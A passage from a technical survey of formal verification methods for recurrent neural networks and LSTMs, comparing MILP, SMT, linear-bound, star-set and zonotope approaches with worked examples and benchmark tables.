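z_t = ReLU(y_1 − y_2 + z_(t−1)),   z_0 = 0
```

The requirement is z ≤ 2. The interval for y_1 is [0, 1] and the one for y_2 is [0, 2], so the intervals allow y_1 − y_2 to be as high as 1. The upper bound on z therefore rises by 1 at each step. This bound is enough to prove the requirement at step 2 but not at step 3, where it reaches 3.

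However, the intervals also show that x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so y_2 = x_1 + x_2. If x_2 is at least x_1, then y_1 − y_2 = −2x_1. Otherwise, y_1 − y_2 = −x_1 − x_2. Neither value is ever positive, so z always stays at 0. The bound of 3 came entirely from treating y_1 and y_2 as independent.

The amount of work the first pass saves depends on the input ranges. In the toy network's robustness query, with inputs in [0, 2] and [1, 3], the sum inside each ReLU is never negative, so both ReLUs are always on and the query reduces to one linear program. When the inputs range over [−3, 3], the pass can't fix the state of any ReLU, because each one can be on or off. Accumulating errors also leave more ReLUs undecided later in the run.

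### The Lunar Lander comparison

Hosseini and colleagues compared all three approaches on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags in wind. The agent observes five numbers (its position, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground) and chooses among four actions. Its network has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement is that the lander's tilt is less than ε after t steps, for ε = π/30, π/20 and π/10. The table gives the range of solving times in seconds across the three values of ε, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per query.

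| Steps | Unrolling (RNSVerify) | Recursive encoding | Recursive encoding with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | timeout | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 8 | timeout | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Most of the progress came from encoding each step once, which made verification about a hundred times faster at five steps. A five-step query with repeated unrollings contains 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 copies of the 64 recurrent units, or 960 ReLUs, before counting the environment. The recursive encoding has one copy per step, so ten steps need 640.

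Bounds helped less, except at one and two steps, where the intervals alone proved the property almost instantly. Hosseini and colleagues describe the speed-up over the plain recursive encoding at larger horizons as around an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it is a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 from four to eight steps and 3.5 to 4 at ten. They also credit the intervals alone with the result at three steps for ε = π/30 but not for the two looser limits, which is puzzling because any interval that keeps the tilt below π/30 also keeps it below π/20.

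Ten steps is still very short in this game, where a landing can take hundreds. The best method took 8 to 11 times as long to solve ten steps as five. If that rate continued, 15 steps would take an hour or two and 20 steps most of a day. The same implementation ran on systems with two and four agents, though with smaller networks.

Jacoby and colleagues, who use invariants to avoid unrolling altogether, also took RNSVerify as the baseline for their tool.

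### Exact constraints for curved activations

None of these encodings is exact for an LSTM, because a MILP can only approximate the LSTM's gates. Hosseini and colleagues note that their framework could handle LSTMs, but their experiments use only ReLU networks.

Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023), in *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, keep the non-linear activation functions and use a different solver, iSAT. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for values that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. Unlike most such solvers, iSAT accepts non-linear constraints, including exponentials and other transcendental functions. It can therefore take the LSTM equations unchanged, once per step, together with the allowed inputs and the negated safety property.

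iSAT keeps an interval for each variable and uses the constraints to shrink it, in both directions. For example, take the LSTM cell update c = f·c_old + i·g, with c_old in [0, 2], the forget gate f in [0.5, 0.9], the input gate i in [0, 0.5] and the candidate value g in [−0.4, 0.4]. Suppose the violation requires c ≥ 1.9. The product i·g is at most 0.2, so f·c_old must be at least 1.7, which requires f ≥ 0.85 and c_old ≥ 1.89. In turn, f·c_old is at most 1.8, so i·g must be at least 0.1, which requires i ≥ 0.25 and g ≥ 0.2. Inverting the sigmoid then shows that the weighted sum inside the forget gate must be at least 1.73. That narrows the inputs and the previous hidden state, and so on back through the run.

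When the intervals stop shrinking, the solver splits one of them and tries each part, as Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) describe in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*. If an interval becomes empty, that part contains no violation, and the solver backtracks. If this happens for every part, the solver has proved the property. If the intervals become very small without becoming empty, iSAT reports a candidate solution, which may or may not be a real counterexample. The method can therefore prove safety but does not always reach a definite answer. This is unsurprising, since nobody knows whether fixed-horizon LSTM queries are decidable.

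This kind of solver can handle only small networks. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues used a related version, iSAT3, to check a pendulum controller with curved activations and already found it challenging at 26 nodes. Grundt and colleagues, who added a dedicated routine for narrowing intervals through a sigmoid, put the range of recent approaches at roughly 20 to 300 nodes. Those figures are for feed-forward networks. Each LSTM unit adds five curved functions and three products at every step, so ten units over ten steps add 500 curved functions and 300 products. Moradkhani's 2024 doctoral thesis on verification with iSAT, *Verification of Neural Networks Containing Non-Linear Activation Functions*, still lists network size among the main obstacles for both MILP and SMT solvers.

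## Bounding an LSTM with linear functions

Robustness verifiers for LSTMs give up completeness to avoid exact solving. They bound each nonlinear operation from below by one linear function and from above by another, then work with the linear functions alone. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) were, to their knowledge, the first to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent networks. Their tool, *POPQORN*, covers plain RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs.

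### Substituting backwards

The toy network shows why linear bounds beat intervals. Its output can rise by at most 3 between the first step and the second, but intervals allow a rise of 6. The sum inside the second ReLU, h_1 + x_2, lies between −3 and 6. On that range ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line between its endpoints, 2/3·(z + 3). Substituting the line for the ReLU gives

```
h_2 − h_1 ≤ 2/3·(h_1 + x_2 + 3) − h_1
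          = −1/3·h_1 + 2/3·x_2 + 2
          ≤ 0 + 2 + 2 = 4
```

The last line uses h_1 ≥ 0 and x_2 ≤ 3. The bound improves from 6 to 4 because the two h_1 terms partly cancel before any numbers are substituted. In the second line, h_1 has a negative coefficient, so an upper bound on the expression requires a lower bound on h_1. In general, to compute an upper bound, the verifier uses the upper function where the coefficient is positive and the lower function where it is negative.

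For an LSTM classifier, the expression to bound is the score margin, the right class's score minus another class's score. One round of substitution takes it back through one time step:

1. The margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden values. The verifier replaces each of them, o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t), with a linear function of c_t and of the weighted sum inside the output gate.
2. The cell state c_t is itself the sum of two products, f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) and i_t ⊙ g_t. The verifier replaces both in the same way.
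3. The weighted sums inside the gates are already linear in x_t and h_(t−1), so this substitution is exact.

What remains is linear in x_t, h_(t−1) and c_(t−1). The verifier repeats the round until only the inputs and the initial state are left. If each input may move by up to ε, the smallest margin is then simple to compute:

```
minimum = value at the original inputs − ε · (sum of |coefficients|)
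```

Each linear function is valid only over a limited range, so the verifier must first compute the range of every gate and cell value. It does this by the same backward substitution, starting with the first time step. A larger ε widens the ranges and changes the linear functions, so there is no formula for the largest ε the method can certify, and Ko and colleagues find it by binary search.

In their formulation, POPQORN compares the lowest possible score of the right class with the highest possible score of each other class. Ryou and colleagues' verifier, PROVER, substitutes backwards from the difference between the two scores, so shared terms can cancel, as h_1 did above.

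### Two planes around a product

An LSTM multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh in two places and a sigmoid by the old cell state in a third. Each product is a curved surface over two variables, so the linear functions that enclose it are planes. For the first kind, the verifier knows that x lies between l_x and u_x and that y lies between l_y and u_y. It needs six coefficients such that

```
A_l·x + B_l·y + C_l  ≤  σ(x)·tanh(y)  ≤  A_u·x + B_u·y + C_u
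```

at every point of that rectangle, with as little space as possible between the planes.

Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and y from 0 to 1. Then σ(x) lies between 0.269 and 0.731 and tanh(y) between 0 and 0.762, so plain intervals put the product between 0 and 0.557. In effect these are two horizontal planes. A better pair is

```
0.2·y  ≤  σ(x)·tanh(y)  ≤  0.14·x + 0.28·y + 0.14
```

The lower plane holds because tanh bends downwards on this range, so it stays above the line between its endpoints, which gives tanh(y) ≥ 0.761y. Multiplying by the smallest value of σ(x) gives σ(x)tanh(y) ≥ 0.204y.

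The upper plane is valid if the gap between it and the surface, measured as plane minus surface, is never negative. A smooth function on a rectangle has its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. The gaps at the corners are 0 at (−1, 0), 0.28 at (1, 0), 0.075 at (−1, 1) and 0.003 at (1, 1). The slope along the edge is not zero anywhere on the four edges. The only interior point where both slopes are zero is near (−0.33, 0.66), where the gap is 0.037. The minimum gap is therefore 0, so the plane is valid.

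At the centre of the rectangle the planes are 0.18 apart, compared with 0.557 for the horizontal ones, so they enclose about a third of the volume. Their extreme values, 0 and 0.56, are no tighter than the interval bounds. The planes help when x or y also occurs elsewhere in the calculation. If the margin is σ(x)·tanh(y) − 0.15y + 0.02, intervals give a lower bound of 0 − 0.15 + 0.02 = −0.13, which is too low to show that the margin is positive. The lower plane gives a bound of 0.2y − 0.15y + 0.02, which is at least 0.02, so the margin is positive.

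### POPQORN and Cert-RNN

POPQORN searches for each plane by gradient descent, adjusting the coefficients in small steps to reduce the gap. The search is slow because an LSTM layer with 32 units needs 192 planes per time step.

Ko and colleagues tested POPQORN on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut each 28-by-28-pixel image into strips and gave the network one strip per step. For an LSTM with 32 units, the average perturbation POPQORN could certify was 0.020 per pixel over four steps, 0.017 over seven and 0.010 over fourteen. Raising the number of units to 128 hardly changed the four-step figure. On 16 graphics processors (GPUs), 1,000 images took about 4 hours at four steps and a day at fourteen, or roughly 4 and 23 GPU-minutes per image.

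They also ran an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. The perturbations it found averaged 0.25 over four steps and 0.31 over fourteen. The true minimum lies between the certified figure and the attack's, which is 13 times larger at four steps and 32 times larger at fourteen. Since the longer networks were no easier to attack, the certified figure probably falls more because the bounds get looser than because the networks get weaker.

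POPQORN can also certify one step at a time with the rest of the input fixed. In a question that the network classified as asking about an entity, "name" was among the three words with the smallest certified perturbation. The perturbation is a distance between word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network, so a certificate covers another word only if that word's vector lies within the certified distance.

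In *Cert-RNN* (2021), Du, Ji and colleagues replaced the search with formulas that give the planes for each case, depending on the ranges of the two variables. They also represented the possible values as a zonotope, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared error terms between −1 and 1. For example, if p = 2 + 3e and q = 1 + 2e, then p − q = 1 + e, which lies between 0 and 2, while interval arithmetic would give −4 to 6. Weighted sums lose no precision in this form, so all the error comes from the nonlinear operations.

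On a version of MNIST that records digits as pen strokes, Cert-RNN certified perturbations 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's for a small plain RNN. For a small LSTM, it took 2.66 minutes on average against POPQORN's 46.78, making it about 18 times as fast, although Du and colleagues also give the factor as 23. When they used the certificates to compare defences, training a network on adversarial examples made it only slightly more robust, while training it to have tight interval bounds helped much more.

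### PROVER: sampling, correction and several planes

Ryou and colleagues turn the search into a small linear program. PROVER picks 100 random points in the rectangle and finds the plane that stays below the surface at all of them with the smallest total gap. The program is quick to solve because its only unknowns are A_l, B_l and C_l. PROVER finds the upper plane the same way.

A plane that is valid at 100 points may still cross the surface between them. PROVER therefore computes the largest violation over the whole rectangle and shifts the plane by that amount. It checks the corners, edges and interior as in the example above, using Fermat's theorem that a smooth function has zero slope at any interior maximum or minimum. For σ(x)·tanh(y), the interior points of zero slope come from a degree-four equation, which can be solved exactly. For σ(x)·y, the interior needs no check because any point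 of zero slope there is a saddle.

Suppose the random points had missed the area around (−1, 0) and the linear program had returned 0.14x + 0.28y + 0.13 as the upper plane. The function would exceed this plane by at most 0.01, at that corner, so PROVER would raise the constant to 0.14.

Even the tightest plane for one product may be a poor choice for the network as a whole. In the example, 0.1x + 0.4y − 0.1 is another valid lower plane. It has the same height at the centre as 0.2y, so it encloses the same volume. But the two give different results once other terms come in:

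| Expression to bound from below | With 0.2y | With 0.1x + 0.4y − 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| σ(x)·tanh(y) − 0.15y | 0 | −0.2 |
| σ(x)·tanh(y) − 0.1x − 0.3y | −0.2 | −0.1 |

PROVER's second mode handles this by keeping several planes. It splits the rectangle along each diagonal and samples the four resulting triangles separately, which gives four candidate planes besides the original. It then uses a weighted average of the five. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so PROVER can adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the final margin and stop at any time without losing soundness. Each wrong class needs its own run, so a digit classifier needs nine runs and a speech classifier with 35 words needs 34.

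Ryou and colleagues illustrate this with a single LSTM cell that has two hidden units and one input x between −1.2 and 1.2. The weighted sum inside every gate is x for the first unit and 0.5x + 1 for the second, and the property to prove is h_2 > h_1. With one plane per bound, PROVER can show only that h_2 − h_1 is at least −0.11. The averaged planes raise this lower bound to 0.01, which proves the property. The true minimum is about 0.10.

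On MNIST, with a perturbation of 0.01 on every pixel, PROVER certified these shares of 100 correctly classified digits:

| LSTM layers × units | Steps | One plane | Averaged planes | Seconds per digit (averaged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 4 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 2 × 32 | 4 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 3 × 32 | 4 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 1 × 128 | 4 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 1 × 32 | 7 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

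Each extra layer lowers the share with one plane but not with averaged planes. Ryou and colleagues suspect this is because the additional weights give the optimiser more ways to find a proof. More time steps worsen the results in both modes.

In a comparison on ten digits, where the perturbation affected only the first of seven steps, PROVER took 65 seconds per digit with one plane and 348 seconds with averaged planes. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per digit and certified smaller perturbations.

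Ryou and colleagues also verified speech classifiers, and say they were the first to do so. Before the sound reaches the network, a preprocessing stage cuts it into frames, squares the strength of each frequency and takes logarithms, so the verifier has to bound these operations too. A linear lower bound on the square can fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined, so PROVER adjusts the bound's slope to keep it positive. On a set of spoken digits with noise at −80 dB, the certified share fell from 70% to 20% when plain intervals replaced the linear bounds on the preprocessing.

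The classifier for the Google Speech Commands recordings, which contain 35 different words, had two layers of 50 units. PROVER certified 75% of correctly classified recordings against noise at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Noise at −100 dB peaks at 1/100,000 of the recording's peak. An ordinary 16-bit recording already has rounding errors of up to 1/65,536 of its full range, so these certificates cover less noise than the file format adds. The stronger noise in the spoken-digit test, at −80 dB, peaks at only 1/10,000 of the recording's peak.

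The largest network in the study had four layers of 256 units and recognised six activities, such as walking, from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data. Averaged planes certified more inputs than single planes on this network too.

### DeepPrism: penalising tilt

Lin and colleagues object that PROVER finds the upper and lower planes separately, without accounting for how they fit together. Their verifier DeepPrism, from late 2025, treats the two planes as the top and bottom of a solid with vertical sides, which they call a truncated rectangular prism. It minimises a combination of the prism's volume and surface area. The volume is the area of the prism's rectangular cross-section times the distance between the planes at the rectangle's centre, so this part of the objective no longer depends on random samples.

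The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the distance at the centre is the upper plane's height minus the lower plane's, and neither plane's constraints depend on the other. Minimising the distance is therefore the same as lowering the upper plane and raising the lower one independently. Lin and colleagues themselves point out that PROVER's objective is also equivalent with enough sample points.

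Including surface area changes the result. Instead of the exact area, DeepPrism adds up how far each plane's corners are from its height at the centre, which penalises tilt. In the example, the total is 0.4 for the lower plane 0.2y and 0.8 for the plane 0.1x + 0.4y − 0.1. They enclose equal volumes, so DeepPrism would choose 0.2y, the flatter plane. Lin and colleagues give volume a weight of 0.674, which they found by trying values in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the best average margin. The weight affects only how tight the bounds are, so tuning it cannot make a certificate invalid.

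They compared DeepPrism with PROVER and with the method from *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023), which uses a refined kind of zonotope. The table gives the share of MNIST digits that each method certified with one plane per bound and a perturbation of 0.012. In this test, PROVER and DeepPrism both took between 1 and 7 seconds per digit.

| LSTM layers × units | Steps | RNN-Guard | PROVER | DeepPrism |
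|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 4 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 2 × 32 | 4 | 25% | 49% | 68% |
| 3 × 32 | 4 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 1 × 64 | 4 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 1 × 128 | 4 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 1 × 32 | 7 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism's lead over PROVER is much smaller on other data. On Google Speech Commands at −100 dB, DeepPrism certified 46% in 15 seconds and PROVER 44% in 18 seconds. On movie reviews, DeepPrism certified 84% and PROVER 77% for a perturbation of 0.05 in the word embeddings. At 0.09, they certified 28% and 27%.

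Averaging several planes also removes most of the difference between the two tools, since gradient descent can make up for a poor starting plane. Drawing the candidate planes from smaller pieces of the rectangle matters more in some networks than in others. For the two-layer LSTM at a perturbation of 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of digits in 22 seconds with four triangles, and 64% in 38 seconds with sixteen small rectangles. For the one-layer LSTM with 32 units, both divisions gave 23%. At seven steps, no division gave more than 3%.

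### Bounding the difference between two networks

Engineers often compress a network before installing it on a phone or other small device, for example by storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. *DiffRNN* (Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues, 2020) verifies that the compressed network's outputs stay within a chosen distance of the original's on every allowed input. The two networks can differ only in their weights.

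Bounding each network separately and subtracting the results gives loose bounds. As a test, Mohammadinejad and colleagues gave POPQORN two identical networks, joined so that the output was their difference. The true difference is always zero, but POPQORN could not prove that it was below 2.

DiffRNN instead carries the difference itself from step to step. If h and h′ are the hidden states of the two networks and W and W′ their weights, then

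```
W′h′ − Wh = W′(h′ − h) + (W′ − W)h
```

Both terms on the right are small when the networks are similar. For the activation function, suppose a sigmoid's input is x in one network and x + 0.01 in the other, with x between −1 and 1. Separate intervals for the two outputs allow them to differ by up to 0.46. But the sigmoid is steepest at zero, so the difference σ(x + 0.01) − σ(x) is largest at x = −0.005, where it is only 0.0025. DiffRNN finds such maxima with a formula for each case.

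DiffRNN has no formula for bounding the products in an LSTM, each of which involves four variables (two values and their two differences). Instead, it searches numerically for the extremes and checks the resulting bound with dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints. If the check shows that the bound is too tight, DiffRNN loosens it slightly and tries again.

The experiments rounded weights from 32 to 16 bits and allowed either small changes to every input value or arbitrary changes to three. On plain RNNs, DiffRNN proved 1,100 of 1,200 queries, by the counts in its paper's tables, and POPQORN proved about 620. The experiments also covered LSTMs that recognise human activities from phone sensors, with either 3 steps and 32 or 64 units, or 11 steps and 8 units. On these, DiffRNN proved all 600 queries with an allowed difference of 0.1, and POPQORN proved none. Neither tool proved any queries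 for LSTMs on MNIST, where DiffRNN's bounds became loose after two steps.

A proof of this kind can extend a robustness certificate from the original network to the compressed one. If no score changes by more than 0.1, a class that leads by more than 0.2 in the original still leads after compression. The proof accounts for the rounding of the weights but not for rounding errors while the network runs, so it covers part of the gap between exact arithmetic and real hardware.

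### What a certificate leaves out over time

A robustness certificate covers one input sequence of fixed length and its close neighbours. A certified share of 64% means that the verifier proved robustness for 64 of 100 test inputs, not that the network has a 64% chance of behaving correctly on the next one.

These certificates also hold only for a known initial hidden state, usually zero. A voice assistant that listens continuously may hear "stop" after an hour of other sounds, when its hidden state is one the certificate does not cover.

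The certificate also doesn't cover most changes in timing. ε limits the difference between each element and the original element at the same step. If a recording starts one frame late, every frame shifts by one step, and the differences can far exceed ε even though a listener would hear the same word.

In a closed loop, small perturbations can grow. If a sensor error makes a controller steer slightly further to the left, the next observation comes from a different place, and after a few steps the observations may be far from the recorded ones. To account for this, a verifier has to bound the environment's response together with the network, as Hosseini and colleagues do. Marzari and Marchesini adapt POPQORN as a baseline for recurrent policies, but bounding the action at one step does not bound where the agent ends up.

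A robust decision can also be wrong. A policy that always accelerates is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes its action. A robustness query doesn't check that a car brakes before it reaches an obstacle, because that requirement relates the actions at many steps to the car's position, and the query includes neither the position nor the obstacle.

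## How errors grow over time, and what reduces them

A bound that is slightly loose after one step can be useless after twenty, because the verifier starts each new step from a set that is already too large and then adds more error. How fast the error grows depends largely on how much information the verifier keeps about the relationships between hidden units.

A network with no inputs and no activation function is enough to show this. Let each step turn a pair of hidden values (a, b) by 45 degrees and shrink it by a tenth:

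```
a_t = 0.636·(a_(t-1) − b_(t-1))
b_t = 0.636·(a_(t-1) + b_(t-1))
```

If both values start between −1 and 1, both lie between −0.35 and 0.35 after ten steps. The computed intervals run from −11.2 to 11.2, which is 32 times too wide. After twenty steps, they are about a thousand times too wide. The intervals are exact after the first step, when each value can reach 1.27. But they also allow a = 1.27 together with b = −1.27, which no starting pair produces. The second step includes such impossible pairs when it computes the next intervals, so those are too wide.

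The same loss occurs in the two-input network of Hosseini and colleagues. Each step adds y_1 − y_2 to the hidden state, where y_1 = ReLU(x_2 − x_1), y_2 = x_1 + x_2 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network's output is always 0, but its interval bound rises to 1, 2 and then 3.

The value y_1 equals 1 only when x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, and y_2 is then also 1. The value y_2 equals 0 only when both inputs are 0, and y_1 is then also 0. The intervals combine y_1 = 1 with y_2 = 0 and give a difference of 1 that no input produces. The hidden state carries this error into the next step, where the verifier adds another error of 1.

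Linear bounds do better because they keep the inputs in the formula. Since x_2 − x_1 lies between −1 and 1, the line above the ReLU is (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2, which gives

```
y_1 − y_2 ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2 − x_1 − x_2
          = 1/2 − 3/2·x_1 − 1/2·x_2  ≤  1/2
```

This halves the false increase, but it still occurs at every step. Linear bounds prove z ≤ 2 up to step 4, while intervals prove it only up to step 2.

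### Splitting the most influential neurons

The remaining 1/2 comes from the gap between the ReLU and the line above it. Splitting the ReLU's input range at zero closes the gap, so the upper bound on y_1 − y_2 is 0 in both halves.

| Method | Bound at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Linear bounds | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, split at the first step only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
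| Linear bounds, split at every step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each split lowers the final bound by 1/2 and doubles the number of cases. After ten steps the linear bound is 5, so proving z ≤ 2 takes six splits and up to 64 cases.

A MILP solver makes such splits as part of its search. Lin and Hong add a small number of them to POPQORN's linear bounds and choose them by their likely effect:

1. If POPQORN's bounds already prove robustness, the verifier stops.
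2. Otherwise it collects every hidden neuron, at every time step, whose input range crosses zero. It scores them with SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among the values that contributed to it, and keeps the top five.
3. It splits the earliest of these at zero and recomputes the bounds for all later steps, once for each half.
4. It splits any half that still fails on the next neuron, with at most 31 splits in total.

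Working in time order makes sense because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens the bounds at later steps. If the verifier runs out of splits, it returns "unknown".

Lin and Hong tested this on plain RNNs, using the first 50 examples each from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs that they cut into sequences, and a set of handwritten digits recorded as pen strokes. For each example, they raised the perturbation radius in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN failed to certify it, then tried splitting at that radius. The table shows how many examples splitting certified, out of 50 unless stated.

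| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 16 of 47 | 34 | 26 | 15 |
| CIFAR10 | 24 | 16 | 21 | 12 | 11 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 6 |

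A success in this test may mean that the certified radius grew by only 0.001, so the table shows how often splitting helps but not by how much. The success rate falls overall with longer sequences, as the small example would suggest, since a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error in a longer run.

Splitting usually helps tanh networks more than ReLU networks at 16 units, and ReLU networks more at 64. Lin and Hong suggest that tightening the bounds on a few tanh curves is enough to change the result in a narrow network, while in a wide one it matters more that splitting a ReLU makes its bounds exact.

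Splitting always adds time, and tanh networks consistently take longer to verify than ReLU networks. Each half of a split ReLU is a straight line that needs no approximation, but each half of a split tanh is still a curve, so the verifier has to fit new lines to it in every branch. Computing the SHAP scores takes about the same time for both.

It can also be better to cut a smooth curve somewhere other than zero, so for LSTMs Lin and Hong choose the cut that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. On MNIST with 8 hidden units, this recovered 38 of 49 failures at two steps, 23 of 50 at four and 15 of 50 at seven.

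### Star sets

Another remedy is to represent the hidden states by a set that keeps the linear connections between them. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, use star sets. A star consists of all vectors of the form

```
x = c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_m·v_m,   where  C·α ≤ d
```

Here c is the centre, v_1 to v_m are fixed basis vectors, and the variables α_1 to α_m have to satisfy the linear constraints C·α ≤ d. The zonotopes in Cert-RNN are the special case in which each variable ranges from −1 to 1 with no other constraints. One time step of a plain RNN takes three operations:

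1. Multiplying the hidden-state star by W_h changes its centre and basis vectors and leaves the constraints alone.
2. Adding the star of possible inputs, multiplied by W_x, adds the two centres and joins the two lists of basis vectors and constraints. This is a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set.
3. The ReLU cuts the star in two wherever a unit's input can have either sign. One part keeps the unit's value and the other sets it to zero.

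The toy network with a second unit that stores the previous output shows the benefit. Its inputs range from −3 to 3. If the first ReLU is on, h_1 = α_1, with α_1 between 0 and 3. The second input adds a variable α_2 between −3 and 3. If the ReLU is on again, the hidden state is

```
(h_2, h_1) = (α_1 + α_2, α_1),   where  α_1 + α_2 ≥ 0
```

The rise h_2 − h_1 equals α_2, which is at most 3. The star therefore excludes the infeasible state (6, 0), and the emergency stop cannot occur because it requires a rise of more than 4. The same limit holds in the three other stars, where at least one of the two ReLUs is off.

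Cutting at every undecided ReLU makes the method exact, but n hidden units can produce up to 2^(nT) stars after T steps. It also never merges stars that have become equal. In the network of Hosseini and colleagues, exact mode would cut at y_1 in every step and hold about a million stars after 20 steps, all giving z = 0.

Tran and colleagues measured this growth on a small speaker-recognition network, using 25 inputs that each stayed constant over time and a perturbation of 0.01. At 20 steps, 19 of the 25 queries took less than a second. For the slowest query, the number of output stars rose from 3 at five steps to 34 at ten, 377 at fifteen and 4,181 at twenty, while the time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. On average, exact mode was still about ten times as fast as RNSVerify at 20 steps.

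The approximate mode avoids cutting. For a ReLU whose input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it introduces a new variable β for the output, with three constraints:

```
β ≥ 0
β ≥ x
β ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l)
```

These constraints describe a triangle around the ReLU's graph. The verifier then keeps a single star and adds one variable and three constraints to it at each undecided ReLU. On Hosseini and colleagues' network, this gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the same values as linear bounds give.

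Finding tight values of l and u takes two linear programs per unit. A relaxation setting replaces some or all of them with quick estimates. The next table compares replacing none of them with replacing all of them on larger speaker-recognition networks, each with two recurrent layers followed by five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs.

| Recurrent units | Steps | Proved, linear programs | Seconds | Proved, estimates | Seconds |
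|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 5 | 23 of 25 | 0.04 | 21 of 25 | 0.01 |
| 2 + 2 | 10 | 21 | 0.52 | 13 | 0.04 |
| 2 + 2 | 20 | 9 | 92 | 6 | 0.28 |
| 4 + 4 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 22 | 0.02 |
| 4 + 4 | 10 | 25 | 4.2 | 14 | 0.05 |
| 4 + 4 | 20 | 21 | 509 | 12 | 0.43 |

With linear programs, most proofs for the larger network still succeed up to 20 steps, but the time grows more than 7,000-fold. With estimates, the time stays below half a second, but about half of the proofs fail. Some of the unproved inputs may actually not be robust, particularly in the smaller network.

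Tran and colleagues also compared their method with RnnVerify, the invariant-based tool by Jacoby and colleagues. Over 2,850 queries on six networks, approximate stars proved 2,463 with linear programs and 1,978 with estimates, while RnnVerify proved 2,191. But the comparison is questionable because, on the small network at 20 steps, exact mode reported counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs, while RnnVerify had reported all 25 as robust. RnnVerify reported all 25 as robust even with a perturbation of 1, a hundred times as large.

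Two sound verifiers cannot disagree about the same query, so either one has an error or they were checking different queries. Running the network on one of the counterexamples would help settle this. Instead, Tran and colleagues show the output ranges for one set of counterexamples, in which the wrong speaker can score highest. Until someone resolves the disagreement, RnnVerify's total of 2,191 proofs is hard to interpret.

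### Keeping the connection to the environment

Using the Minkowski sum treats the next input as independent of the hidden state. This is correct for an open-loop query, but in a closed loop it ignores the feedback. Suppose the environment always returns the input −h when the toy network outputs h, so that the next output is always 0. If h ranges from 0 to 3, the sum combines [0, 3] and [−3, 0] as if they were unrelated and allows an output of 3.

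The tool paper *NNV* (2020) describes how star sets can avoid this for feed-forward controllers. The state of the controlled system and the control input share the same variables α, so each step preserves their relationship. Zhang and Xu preserve this relationship for recurrent controllers with hybrid zonotopes, a different kind of set. Some of a hybrid zonotope's variables range from −1 to 1, others must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations connect them. Each two-valued variable records whether a ReLU is on or off, so one hybrid zonotope can represent all the pieces that exact star reachability stores separately.

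Every undecided ReLU adds one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations. To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu cap the number of binary variables and assign them to the ReLUs whose triangle approximations have the largest area, which is −l·u/2 for an input range [l, u]. A ReLU with input range [−1, 1] has an area of 0.5, while one with range [−0.1, 3] has an area of only 0.15 because almost all of its range is positive. ReLUs are ranked across all layers and time steps together, and those not assigned a binary variable use the triangle approximation.

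The main example is a pair of carts connected by springs. A recurrent network with 4 units approximates the carts, and another with 8 units controls them. By the fifth step, only nine ReLUs could be either on or off, so nine binary variables were enough for an exact result. The same sets can be used in reverse to find all starting states that lead to an unsafe region, but checking whether a set touches that region requires solving a MILP at each step, so the solver still has to handle exponentially many on/off patterns.

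### Bounding sensitivity instead of outputs

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, bound how strongly the last output reacts to changes. They compare two runs of N steps, with inputs x and x′ and initial hidden states h_0 and h_0′, and look for the smallest number L that they can prove satisfies

```
‖y_N′ − y_N‖  ≤  L · ‖(x′, h_0′) − (x, h_0)‖
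```

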